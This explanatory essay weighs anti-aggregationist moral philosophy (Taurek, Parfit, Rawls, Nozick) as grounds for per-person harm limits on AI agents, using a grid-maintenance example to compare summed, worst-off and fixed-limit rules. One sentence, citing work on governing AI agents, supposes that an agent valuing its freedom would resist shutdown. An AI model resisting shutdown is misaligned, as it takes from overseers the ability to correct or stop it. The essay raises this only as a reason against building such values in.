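# Anti-aggregationist arguments as grounds for per-person harm limits on AI agents

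## What a per-person harm limit is and what it replaces

A per-person harm limit is a rule that forbids an AI agent from doing anything that would leave any individual worse off by more than a stated amount, however much other people stand to gain. An AI agent here means software that acts on someone's behalf, such as by making a payment or changing a database itself, where an older system would have advised a person to do it. A designer can instead add up the harm an action does to everybody and penalize the agent for the total. The two approaches often lead to the same action, but they differ when one option hurts one person badly and the other hurts many people a little.

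Philosophers have argued about that kind of choice for decades. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes a passage from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* in which a man is trapped in a television transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Some philosophers deny that the viewers' small losses, however many viewers there are, add up to something that outweighs his suffering. This position is called anti-aggregationism, where aggregation means adding up harms or benefits to different people and deciding by the total. It appears to offer strong support for a per-person limit, although much of the literature concerns whom to rescue, and its authors rarely had to pick a number for a machine.

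### Side effects on other people

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose designers carefully tested it for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but which drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. The car does this without malfunctioning, because driving fast through puddles is the best policy if the objective counts travel time but not splashing pedestrians. Designers cannot list in advance everything people care about, so such gaps in the objective are normal.

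*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a stricter definition for software agents, designed for insurers. An action has side effects if it meets two conditions. First, it must change what is likely to happen to a designated outside thing, such as a financial ledger, a persistent database or a security permission, compared with the agent doing nothing. Second, the agent must be unable to undo the change cheaply and quickly by itself. Payments, sent emails and code deployments count, but the agent's internal reasoning does not.

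Neither definition requires that anyone be harmed, and a changed database may hurt nobody. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) takes up an earlier remark by Amodei and colleagues that "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." On this view, the concern is externalities, meaning bad effects on anyone other than the agent and its user. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. The robot should not finish the milk if others will want some later, and it must not contaminate the food of a student with a severe allergy. Finishing the milk would be a small nuisance to several people, while the allergen could do grave harm to one.

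Society uses fines and prison to deter people from harming others. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how taking either away would deter them. Building in those values could also backfire, since an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Designers therefore tend to add a penalty to the agent's objective that lowers its score when its actions make others worse off. When those actions affect more than one person, the designer needs a rule for turning a list of individual harms into a decision.

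### Three rules

The people an action might affect are numbered from 1 to n, and hᵢ(x) is the harm that option x does to person i. Harm is how far the person falls below a baseline, the state of affairs used to judge whether someone is harmed. It is zero for anyone who does not fall below the baseline.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers three options for the baseline. Using the state in which the agent started can penalize it for changes it did not cause. Using the state the world would be in had the agent never acted has other problems. The paper chooses the state that would follow if the agent skipped only the current step, so that the agent is not penalized for doing nothing or penalized several times for one action.

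The summed penalty equals the total harm to everyone:

H(x) = h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

If two options do the agent's job equally well, it takes the one with the smaller H.

The worst-off rule, which economists call maximin, has the agent choose the option under which the person who fares worst fares best. When everybody starts from the same level, that person is simply the one who loses most, so the agent picks the x with the smallest value of

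M(x) = the largest of h₁(x), h₂(x), …, hₙ(x)

The fixed limit uses the same quantity and compares it with a number L that the designer sets in advance:

x is permitted only if M(x) ≤ L

Of the three, the sum is the usual choice. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes adding up utilities and choosing the largest total as the most commonly accepted method across the social sciences, philosophy and AI development, and says researchers often adopt it without reflection. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), for example, says it argues for no particular ethical theory, but then defines the "ground-truth" moral value of a course of action through a welfare function that adds up a term for each affected entity and each interacting pair. Alternatives exist in the technical literature. Alamdari and colleagues, for instance, give reward formulas for a worst-off version as well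 as a summed one.

### The grid-maintenance example

An AI agent schedules maintenance on an electricity grid. One job has to be done tonight, and the agent can do it in two ways that are equally good for the grid. Option A cuts power to one home, where someone depends on medical equipment. Option B causes a brief flicker for 10,000 people. The baseline is that everyone's supply stays on. The harm figures are invented, and only their relative size matters.

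| | Option A: one home loses power | Option B: 10,000 people see a flicker |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to each person affected | 100 | 0.05 |
| Total harm | 100 | 500 |
| Largest single harm | 100 | 0.05 |

Under the summed penalty, the agent chooses A because 100 is less than 500. It would choose A with any number of flickers above 2,000. Under the worst-off rule, it chooses B, however many flickers are added. A fixed limit of 20 rules out A and allows B.

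The last two rules agree here, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose the patient has a backup battery, so option A does a harm of only 19. The worst-off rule still requires B. The fixed limit permits both options, and if the designer then uses total harm to choose between them, the agent cuts off the patient. A fixed limit also doesn't account for how many people fall just below it. An option that does a harm of 19 to each of 10,000 people, 190,000 in total, passes a limit of 20, while an option that does a harm of 21 to a single person does not. Anyone who defends a fixed limit has to accept both results or add something to the limit that deals with them.

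Radiation protection combines a per-person limit with a concern for the number of people exposed. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which sets out the field's principles, limits the total dose any individual may receive from regulated sources in planned situations, except for patients' medical exposure. Below that limit, there is still a duty to keep exposure low overall, which covers both the number of people exposed and the size of each dose, and takes economic and social factors into account. This precedent is good evidence that an institution can apply a limit while also considering numbers, but it does not settle whether the limit has an anti-aggregationist moral justification.

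### Comparing harms and adding them

Using the figures 100 and 0.05 assumes that one scale can measure both the patient's loss and that of a stranger across town. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *Quantifying Harm* that the "obvious" rule of summing presupposes this, since it treats one person's harm of 1 exactly like another's.

A per-person rule still depends on comparisons between people, even though it never lumps them together. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) observes that without such comparisons, the worst-off rule could not identify who is worst off, just as the sum could give no meaning to the idea that some people's gains outweigh other people's losses.

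The two rules need different comparisons, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry separates comparisons of level (is Ann at least as well off in this outcome as Bob is in that one?) from comparisons of units (how many times larger is Ann's loss than Bob's?). The worst-off rule needs only levels, so a designer can apply it with just a ranking of the harms. The sum needs only units, so a designer who uses it must get the proportions between harms right. If every harm in the grid example is squared, the harms stay in the same order, so the patient is still the person who loses most and the worst-off rule still leads to B. But the totals become 10,000 for option A and 25 for option B, so the summed penalty now leads to B instead of A.

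A fixed limit requires even less information. The designer only has to know whether each person's harm would exceed the limit, provided the limit marks the same severity for everyone. Deciding where to set the limit is a separate question.

*Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* challenges this division. It argues that, under some very general conditions, anyone who can compare utility levels across people can also compare utility differences. If so, the worst-off rule's lighter demand for information is partly illusory. Anti-aggregationists can accept this without weakening their position. Suppose the patient's loss is exactly 2,000 times as large as the loss to one person who sees a flicker. This comparison between two people doesn't establish that 2,000 flickers, spread over 2,000 people, are together as bad as the patient's loss, which is the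 claim anti-aggregationists dispute.

The claim that nobody can compare one person's harm with another's is a poor defence of a per-person limit, because the limit depends on a common scale of harm. A defence has to accept that harms to different people can be compared, while objecting to adding them together.

### Four questions for any argument

A philosophical argument can be sound and still not support the rule a designer has in mind. Four questions help show where the argument and the rule differ.

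1. Does the argument stop many small harms from outweighing a large one? It has to do so whatever the number. Beckers and colleagues, discussing a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, note that if a moderate headache counts for anything at all, then under simple addition some number of headaches is worse than a premature death. Giving extra weight to severe harms only postpones this. With squared harms the agent spares the patient when 10,000 people face a flicker, but above four million people it goes back to cutting the patient off, and large grids serve more people than that. So-called prioritarian rules, which give more weight to welfare changes for people who are worse off and then add, have the same structure. They may be good rules. They are still sums.

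2. Does the argument give a fixed limit or a relative one? A fixed limit of 20 rules out the harm of 100 to the patient whether the alternative costs each of the others 0.05 or 15. A relative limit moves with what the most affected person on the other side stands to lose, for example by letting a smaller harm count against a larger one only if it reaches some set fraction of it, say a tenth. An engineer can write a fixed limit into a specification once. A relative limit needs fresh information about the alternatives every time the agent acts.

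3. Does the argument cover harm the agent causes, or only help it withholds? In the grid example the agent itself cuts the power. Change the story so that a storm has already knocked out both lines and the agent decides which to repair first, and the same figures describe a choice about whom to help. Many of the philosophers' cases are of this second sort: Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, opens with a choice between saving one person from death and saving some larger number from paralysis or from a mild headache. Tomlin also warns against sliding from one sort to the other. Someone may think we ought to save the many from their headaches without thinking that we may kill the one person to do it. An argument about rescue therefore needs an extra premise before it can govern an agent that does the damage.

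4. What does the argument imply when every option exceeds the limit? Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that some side effects are unavoidable, as when every road to the destination has puddles. If the two ways of doing the maintenance cost somebody 100 and somebody else 30, a limit of 20 forbids both, and refusing to act may be no way out if the line then fails. The worst-off rule still gives an answer (30), but a fixed limit on its own gives none.

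Beckers and colleagues sketch a rule with a built-in answer to the fourth question. They add up everyone's harm and then add a penalty, α, if any group on a predefined list suffers an average harm that exceeds the population's average by more than a margin, β. A group may consist of one person. If every resident is on the list and β is 20, only option A in the original example triggers the penalty, and any α above 400 moves the agent from A to B. But if every option triggers the penalty, the choice again depends only on total harm. In the case of 100 against 30, suppose the first option harms only that one person, while the second also causes 2,000 flickers, for a total of 130. Both options trigger the penalty, so the agent chooses the first, which inflicts a harm of 100 on one person. The rule therefore stops protecting individuals when every option badly hurts somebody, and a designer who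 wants the protection to hold there needs an argument that covers such cases.

### Where the arguments come from

Researchers have started to apply this philosophy to machines. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) draws on Scanlon and proposes that an agent consider each affected party's standpoint and check whether anyone would have sufficient reason to reject the principle it is about to act on. A designer can draw on four types of argument.

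In *Should the numbers count?* (1977), Taurek denied that suffering can be added up across people. He wrote that the discomfort of many people with minor headaches does not "add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine."

John Rawls and Robert Nozick appealed to the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain can make up for a sacrifice within one life but not between two. Nozick used it to defend side constraints, which are limits on what an agent may do to a person that hold even when crossing them would benefit others. *Deontological Side Constraints* likens the passage where he does this to Taurek's.

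In his contractualism, Scanlon judges a principle by the objections that individuals could raise on their own behalf, and compares those objections one by one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contractualism*).

Defenders of limited aggregation, such as Voorhoeve in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), want to keep two judgments that are in tension. The first is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. The second is that we should save one person from death rather than save any number of people from a very minor harm.

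## Whether harms to different people can be added: Taurek and his critics

Taurek's 1977 article is about a person who holds a supply of a life-saving drug. Six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek argued that nobody is obliged to give the drug to the five, though most people would do so without much thought, and that the same would be true if there were fifty of them. If he was right, the summed penalty has no moral basis, because it is designed to make an agent reduce a total that doesn't matter.

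### What David may do and what a stranger may do

Two of Taurek's arguments start from someone who is clearly permitted to favour David. Suppose David owns the drug. Few people would say that he must give it away and die so that five strangers can live. The lecture notes *Taurek's Three Arguments* reconstruct the next step as a principle about accomplices. If David may do something for himself, he may also do it with a helper, and if the two of them may do it together, the helper may do it for him when he can't. On this principle, a stranger who holds the drug may give it to David.

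Now suppose the person with the drug simply knows and likes David. Many people would allow this person to save David. But liking someone is a weak reason, and Taurek wrote that if it can cancel a duty to save five lives, that duty must be "feeble indeed". He concluded that there was no such duty in the first place.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) rejects the inference that if David may save himself, a stranger may save him too. In his example, we can save either X's life or Y's arm. Perhaps Y may save his own arm and let X die, but a bystander who loses nothing either way may not choose the arm, because it isn't the bystander's. The argument from liking David fails in a similar way. A rescuer who loves David would suffer a terrible loss by saving the five, and that may excuse her. If she merely prefers him, few people would agree that she may let the five die.

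Parfit also shows that Taurek's position applies when there is one person on each side and numbers play no part. Taurek thinks we may spare ourselves a small harm rather than spare a stranger a large one, and that it makes no difference whose small harm it is. It follows that we have no duty to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. Parfit could think of nobody else who held this view, and Taurek did not defend it.

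Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, adds that a rescuer may be allowed to save David even though saving the five would be better. He also suspects that Taurek's story is persuasive mainly because David owns the drug. In Lawlor's version, six sick people in the wilderness find the drug in a first-aid kit that belongs to none of them, and asking David to think of the other five no longer sounds outrageous. Lawlor concludes that Taurek has shown, at most, that rights matter more than numbers. These replies defeat both arguments.

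### Worse for whom?

Taurek's third argument is harder to dismiss. As Parfit sets it out, it has two premises. The first is that, unless we have a special obligation, our only moral reason to prevent an outcome is that it would be worse than the alternative. The second is that the deaths of the five would be no worse an outcome than David's death. If both are true, we have no moral reason to save the five rather than David.

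The second premise is the controversial one. Taurek defended it by asking for whom the five deaths would be worse. They would be worse for each of the five, and David's death would be worse for David. When people insisted on knowing which was simply worse, he replied that he could give no satisfactory account of what they meant. He thought it was a mistake to regard people the way we regard valuable objects, such as fine paintings in a museum fire, where someone might sensibly rescue five rather than one because more of them is better. He cared about the loss to the individual, and none of the five would lose more than David.

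Taurek took the same view of pain, writing that suffering "is not additive in this way". He imagined a crowd of people, each facing a slight pain, who ask one person to accept a severe pain because their own pains would add up to an awful sum. He found their request confused at best, and typically outrageous.

Parfit begins his answer with a single person, who might decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine. The comparison is rough, but it makes sense to say that the headaches involve a greater sum of suffering. If fifty people instead have one headache each, and each headache is about as bad as before, together they involve about as much suffering, and "sum" means what it meant before. Taurek can't reply that different people's headaches are impossible to compare, since he writes of one person's pain being fifty times as intense as another's. If he says that a sum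 of pain exists only when somebody feels all of it, Parfit asks why that person shouldn't also have to feel it all at one moment. In that case, making a pain last longer would add no suffering.

Taurek could retreat to the moral claim that when more people are in pain, there is more pain but the outcome is no worse. He presented his view as a natural extension of how most people judge cases where the harms are unequal. Many of us would spare one person a great harm rather than spare any number of people a much smaller one. A defender of Taurek could say that this choice makes sense only if small harms to different people don't add up.

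Parfit offers two other explanations that matter for designing a per-person rule. One is that the person facing the great harm would often end up worst off, and we give priority to the worst off. Parfit tests this by asking whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind rather than save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. The first person has more to lose, but would end up no worse off than the others, since anyone we didn't help would have both conditions. Anyone who would now help the larger group was moved by concern for the worst off. In the grid example, this concern and a limit on individual losses favor the same option because everybody starts equally well off. On a real grid, the two can conflict, because some of the people facing a flicker may already have much worse lives than the patient.

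The other explanation is that the urgency of a person's claim need not match the badness of an outcome. We can believe that it is worse for a million people to be in pain than for one, and still believe that one person's claim to be spared agony comes before any number of claims to be spared something minor. When the harms are equal, we can save the larger group. Parfit does little more than sketch this explanation, but it would give defenders of per-person limits most of what they want without Taurek's scepticism about adding harms together.

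### Coins, lotteries and policies agreed in advance

Taurek said that he might toss a coin to decide whether the five or David gets the drug, and asked, "Why not give each person an equal chance to survive?" Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that Taurek doesn't require the coin toss, though readers often take him to. On this reading, the toss is the best way to express equal concern for all six people, but the rescuer may also save either the five or David without tossing.

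Parfit agrees that there is some reason to give everyone a chance, but thinks that saving four extra lives outweighs it. Lawlor thinks it depends on the case. If we can save either one person or two, a coin toss puts an extra life at risk to give one person a chance. If we can save either 1,000,000 people or 1,000,001, a coin toss puts an extra life at risk to give a million people a chance, and that may be worth doing.

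A weighted lottery is a compromise in which the rescuer rolls a die, saving David on a 1 and the five on any other number. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, note that such schemes are sensitive to numbers but don't require the rescuer to save the greater number outright. Lawlor objects that in a lottery between one person and a million, the million might lose when we could simply have saved them.

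Philosophers designed these procedures for equal harms, and the procedures work badly in the grid case. A coin toss would cut off the patient half the time. A lottery that gave every affected resident one ticket would cut off the patient 10,000 times out of 10,001.

Taurek did allow numbers to matter in one case. If people jointly own a rescue service and must choose a policy before anyone knows who will need it, he wrote, they could all agree to save the greatest number, because that policy gives each of them the best chance of being saved. Munoz-Dardé, in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, also separates the role of numbers in social policy from their role in an individual's duties. A designer writes an agent's rules before anyone knows which jobs will come up, and so is arguably closer to the owners of the rescue service than to the person holding the drug.

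This exception doesn't help the patient, though. Suppose that each of the 10,001 residents is equally likely to be the one who loses power under option A. Each then faces an expected harm of 100/10,001, or about 0.01, compared with 500/10,001, or about 0.05, under option B. If they cared only about expected harm, they would all agree to A, which also has the lower summed penalty. The agreement breaks down once someone knows they are the person with medical equipment at home.

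In *Save the Five*, Barnett (2021) tries to meet Taurek's challenge to justify the importance of numbers. The argument's first premise, which Taurek's followers should accept, is that we should raise a person's chance of survival whenever doing so affects nobody else. Suppose a die roll has sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a big one, and the rescuers don't know who is where. Suppose also that they could choose separately for each person whether to save them only if they are on the small island (a 1/6 chance) or only if they are on the big one (a 5/6 chance). In all but one of the 64 possible combinations of choices, somebody has a 1/6 chance that the rescuers could raise to 5/6 without affecting anyone else. The remaining combination gives everyone a 5/6 chance, and it amounts to sending the rescue ship to the big island and saving the five.

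Taurek's followers can reply that the duty to save the five no longer holds once the rescuers know who is where. But they then have to explain what kind of knowledge would remove that duty. It seems strange that learning a name or a social security number could remove it, though *Save the Five* leaves open the possibility that rich knowledge of the people's lives could. An agent that knows the residents only as account numbers lacks such knowledge.

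### The tie-breaking argument

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon believe that we must save the larger group, and they want to explain why without claiming that more deaths make a worse outcome. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) presents their argument using three people. Suppose Alan and Bob both need medicine, and there is only enough for one of them. The rescuer may save either. Now suppose Christine needs medicine too, and she and Bob need only half of it each, so the rescuer can save either Alan or both of them. If the rescuer may still choose either side, Christine seems to have made no difference, though her life matters as much as the others'. Scanlon wrote that the reason to save her "must at least have the power to break this tie".

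Doggett replies that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view, because the rescuer may now save her and must do so if they save Bob. Alan and Bob each make the same kind of difference. Kamm and Scanlon want her presence to also oblige the rescuer to choose her side, but whether an extra person has that effect is the point on which they and Taurek disagree.

Another of Doggett's cases is a problem even for people who want numbers to count. Fred and George are dying, and the rescuer can save only one of them. Saving George would leave enough medicine to save Helga's finger as well. If any additional reason can break a tie, the rescuer must save George. Doggett, Kamm and Scanlon all think the rescuer may still save Fred. They therefore need to say how large an extra loss must be to break a tie, and Doggett doubts that they can do so without first deciding who should be saved. The same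 problem arises in the grid case if each option cuts off one patient and one option also causes a single flicker. The summed penalty rules out the option with the flicker, while the worst-off rule allows either.

Each side also claims that its view is the one that treats people as equals. Parfit ends his reply to Taurek with "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek thought that always saving the larger group failed to show equal concern for everyone. Muñoz uses voting theory to argue that equality supports neither view. A voting rule is anonymous if the result never depends on which voter holds which preference. It is responsive if one voter can break a tie by changing sides.

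Majority rule and unanimity rule are both anonymous, meaning that neither favours any particular voter, but only majority rule is responsive. Unanimity rule gives every voter a veto, so a group split 51 to 1 is deadlocked, and it remains deadlocked at 50 to 2. Taurek's view resembles unanimity rule. The tie-breaking argument therefore needs responsiveness as well as equality, and Taurek can reject responsiveness. The duty to save the five seems obvious to most people, and Muñoz finds Taurek's view "bordering on incredible", but Muñoz conjectures that no convincing argument from neutral premises can settle the matter.

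### Preferences that go in a circle

Otsuka (2004), in *Skepticism about saving the greater number*, argues that people who deny a duty to save the greater number will contradict themselves. Cohen describes Otsuka's example in *Don't Count on Taurek*. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a rescuer has three pills. One pill restores the use of both arms to any of the first three people, and further pills do nothing more for them. The fourth, Susan, needs more than one pill to benefit as much.

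| Pills given to Susan | Others who regain both arms | What Susan regains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | nothing |
| 1 | 2 | one arm |
| 2 | 1 | both arms |
| 3 | 0 | both arms and one leg |

Otsuka's sceptic accepts that when two people's interests conflict, we should prevent the more serious harm. Each pill given to Susan restores one of her limbs, but it could have restored two limbs to someone else. So giving her none is better than giving her one, one is better than two, and two is better than three. But a sceptic who looks at people one at a time and ignores how many there are must also conclude that giving her all three is better than giving her none, because she would regain three limbs and each of the others would regain only two. The preferences therefore form a circle, and every option is worse than some other.

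Kirsten Meyer replied that all four people start equally badly off and face serious harm, so nobody has the stronger claim and the rescuer should leave the choice to chance. Cohen finds this implausible when one serious harm is much greater than another, and changes the example to reflect this. Without treatment, each person suffers to degree 10n. One pill reduces this to n for any of the first three. For the fourth person, one pill reduces it to 5n, two to n and three to zero, so the successive pills spare her 5n, 4n and n. Each pill would have spared one of the others 9n. But all three together spare her 10n, which is more than any one of the others could be spared, so the comparisons again form a circle.

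Cohen also argues that someone who gives numbers partial weight, for instance through a suitable lottery, can avoid the circle. The contradiction is therefore a problem for Taurek's claim that numbers never count, but not necessarily for everyone who refuses to add people's claims together.

The argument probably doesn't even affect Taurek, because it requires him to agree that the greater harm comes first when one person's interests conflict with another's. If Parfit reads him correctly, Taurek rejects this, since he denies that we must relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. He then avoids the circle only by giving up any duty to protect the person in agony, a duty that anyone justifying a per-person limit has to keep.

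The worst-off rule avoids the circle in another way, by ranking options on a single number, the largest harm to anyone. In Cohen's example, somebody is left suffering 10n whatever the rescuer does, so all four options tie. A fixed limit below 10n forbids all of them. The total harms are 13n, 17n, 22n and 30n, so under the summed penalty the best option is to give the fourth person no pills. The worst-off rule is consistent here, but it ranks leaving one person in full agony as equal to leaving three.

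### What rule an agent could take from Taurek

Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, argues that Taurek should accept the Pareto principle, on which one outcome is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. A rescuer with enough of the drug for two people in the same group would then be wrong to save one and throw the rest away. But on Taurek's view, neither outcome is better when saving one group means losing another.

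Muñoz suggests representing an outcome as a list of values, one for each person. One list beats another only if it is higher in at least one place and lower in none. He proposes this for harms of equal size, and Parfit's reading of Taurek supports extending it to unequal ones. With the patient first, the grid options become:

Option A: (−100, 0, 0, …, 0)

Option B: (0, −0.05, −0.05, …, −0.05)

Neither list beats the other, so the agent may choose either option. This would still be true if only one person faced a flicker.

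An engineer couldn't express this view as an ordinary penalty. Taurek regards saving Aaron as no better or worse than saving Betty, and saving Betty as no better or worse than saving both Aaron and Alex. But saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone. If each option had one fixed score, the first two judgments would require all three options to score the same, which contradicts the third judgment. The closest an engineer could get is a filter that removes wasteful options, followed by a free choice or a coin toss.

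On Taurek's view, small harms cannot outweigh a large one, however many there are, but neither can the large harm outweigh the small ones. A person's loss can block only the judgment that the option harming them is better, so the agent may still choose that option. This differs from a per-person limit, which Muñoz's comparison with a veto may suggest, because such a limit would let anyone facing too great a harm block the option itself.

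Taurek's view also doesn't supply a fixed or a relative limit, because it includes no standard for how much harm is too much. The judgments that Parfit discusses come closer to supplying one. If we should save one person from a harm rather than save any number of people from smaller harms, we get the worst-off rule, at least when everyone starts equally well off. If this holds only when the other harms are much smaller, we get a relative limit. Parfit notes that Taurek did not endorse even the first of these judgments.

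An agent following Taurek could still act when every option exceeded the limit. If one option would do 100 units of harm to one person and the other would do 30 to someone else, the agent may choose either. A designer who wants it to choose the second will need an argument other than Taurek's.

The drug case also concerns help rather than harm. *Taurek's Three Arguments* contrasts two examples from the philosopher Philippa Foot. In one, a doctor has a scarce drug that can save either one patient or five. In the other, the doctor could save five patients by killing someone for their organs. The person's right not to be killed rules this out, even for people who would give the drug to the five. Taurek's conclusion is about cases like the first, and Cohen likewise sets aside harms that the rescuer causes. An agent that cuts off a patient's electricity takes away something the patient already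 has, so its choice is more like the doctor's in the second example.

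## Whether the separateness of persons forbids harming one for the benefit of many

Taurek's view permits an agent to cut off the patient. Rawls and Nozick drew stronger conclusions from a similar thought, that nobody experiences the sum of different people's gains and losses. They also wrote about imposing sacrifices on people, not only about choosing whom to help.

### Trading losses for gains within one life

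People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when they save for old age. In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described how this reasoning can extend to a theory of social justice. A person's well-being consists of satisfactions at different moments of a life. Suppose that a society's well-being likewise consists of its members' satisfactions. If a person may balance this year's losses against next year's gains, it seems that a society may balance one member's losses against another's gains. This leads to classical utilitarianism, which holds that a society is just if its institutions produce the greatest net total of satisfaction. How that total is distributed matters only indirectly, except that a more equal distribution can break a tie.

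Utilitarians have often illustrated this with an impartial spectator, who has perfect sympathy and feels everyone's desires as if they were the spectator's own. The spectator combines these desires into one system and looks for the arrangement that best fulfils it. Rawls compared a lawmaker who follows this method to an entrepreneur working out how to maximize profit. A designer who gives an agent the summed penalty does something similar, because the agent then has to reduce a single number that contains no information about who suffers which harm.

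Rawls objected that this method fuses many people into one. He wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

The grid figures illustrate his point. Suppose a resident can choose between one outage tonight, at a harm of 100, and a flicker every day for a little over 27 years, which makes 10,000 flickers at 0.05 each. The flickers add up to 500, so the resident might sensibly choose the outage. They would bear all of its harm and also get all of the benefit of avoiding the flickers. In the original example, the same harms fall on 10,001 people. The patient bears the 100 and the others avoid the 500. Their benefit does nothing for the patient, and a benefit can compensate for a harm only if the same person gets both.

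This point about compensation is hard to dispute, but it doesn't yet favour option B. If it were always wrong to impose a loss without compensating the person who bears it, option A would be wrong, but so would option B, because each of the 10,000 people would put up with a flicker for the patient's sake and get nothing in return. The argument favours B only if a large uncompensated loss is harder to justify than a small one, which almost everyone will accept, and if small uncompensated losses never add up to something worse than the large one. The second premise is the denial of aggregation that the argument was supposed to establish.

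### Whether separateness rules out adding

In *Two Dogmas of Deontology* (2008), Norcross complains that critics of consequentialism often make the separateness charge but rarely explain it, let alone argue for it. (Consequentialists judge acts by how good their outcomes are.) He finds two objections inside the charge and defends consequentialism against both. One rejects adding across people when judging how good or bad an outcome is, and the other rejects it when judging what somebody may or must do. A person could concede that 10,000 flickers are a worse outcome than one outage and still deny that the agent may cut off the patient to prevent them. Defenders of a per-person limit need only this denial, so they can concede Norcross's argument about outcomes.

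The utilitarian can similarly concede that perhaps nothing compensates the patient, but hold that the loss may still be outweighed. A loss is outweighed if the agent has most reason to choose the option that causes it, whether or not the patient receives anything in return. *Separateness of persons*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example of an art lover who values each painting separately. Such a person will regret losing a unique painting but may still think the sacrifice worth it. The example shows that someone can add values together without treating the things that have them as interchangeable, though it doesn't refute Taurek, who rejected the comparison with paintings. *Separate people have independent value* goes further, arguing that only additive views fully respect separateness, because on those views five people's deaths by torture are five times as bad as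 one.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit attacked the contrast between one life and many by arguing that a person's survival over time consists in physical and psychological links, such as memory and intention, with no further deep fact behind them. Some of these links come in degrees, and someone of seventy may have few of them to the person they were at twenty. If the unity of a life is less deep than we suppose, the boundary between lives may matter less too, and so may any moral principle that relies on it. Shoemaker (2002), in *Disintegrated persons and distributive principles*, examines this reply to Rawls and argues for a moderate view on which psychological connectedness can hold in degrees both within one person and between distinct people.

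But Parfit's argument can also support a different conclusion. If my later self is in some ways like another person, we might conclude either that trading between lives is more acceptable than we thought or that trading within a life is less acceptable. The resident who accepts an outage tonight to avoid decades of flickers would be doing so partly for someone only loosely connected to them. That might be a reason to protect the resident's present self, but it gives no particular reason to stop protecting the patient, who has no such links to the other 10,000 people.

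Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that the separateness of persons is compatible with a form of utilitarianism that adds benefits and harms but gives priority to people who are worse off. In *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation* (2020), he argues that separateness "poses, rather than resolves, questions" about aggregation, and defends aggregation in some cases but not all. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the separateness of persons*, considers several interpretations of separateness and concludes that none is a ground for rejecting aggregation.

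One reply draws on *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey 2012), which argues that the moral weight of a gain or loss must change when the trade-off is between people rather than within one life. If this is right, a designer shouldn't treat the resident's choice and the grid choice alike merely because the figures match. But reweighted gains and losses can still be added, and, as with squared harms, enough flickers would still outweigh the patient's loss.

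Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, thinks existing versions of the objection are too easy for consequentialists to answer, because they target parts of the theory that a subtler consequentialism can amend. Fischer proposes a stronger objection that starts from how consequentialism determines what we should do. If it succeeds, Brink's priority for the worse off may not be enough to answer it.

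On balance, Brink seems to be right. The separateness of persons is a good reason to care about who bears a harm, which a plain sum of harms and benefits ignores, but it forbids adding them up only when combined with a further premise. Rawls and Nozick each added such a premise and reached very different rules.

### What Rawls drew from the objection

Rawls also imagined people agreeing on the principles of their society in what he called the original position, behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, their talents or even what they want from life. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and would accept economic and social inequalities only if these benefited everyone, including the worst off.

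Rawls didn't think separateness alone settled this. He allowed that, for all he had shown in his opening chapter, the parties might still choose some form of utilitarianism. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would, and the grid example illustrates why. Residents who cared only about expected harm would agree to option A before anyone knew who the patient was. They would choose option B only if they had some further reason to protect whoever turned out to be the patient.

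A designer who relies on Rawls's (1974) *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* can't offer extreme caution alone as that further reason, and needs to defend the worst-off rule as fair. A very cautious person would follow the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty, which makes their own worst outcome least bad. But Rawls called that rule and the maximin criterion for distributing goods fairly "two very different things," and he gave reasons for the fairness criterion that did not depend on the rule about uncertainty.

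Rawls also designed his principles for what he called the basic structure, meaning a society's constitution and its main economic and social arrangements. He chose these because they shape people's prospects from the start of their lives. In the revised edition of *Justice as Fairness*, he writes that we have no reason to assume in advance that the same principles hold for all cases, and that his principles "may not work for the rules and practices of private associations."

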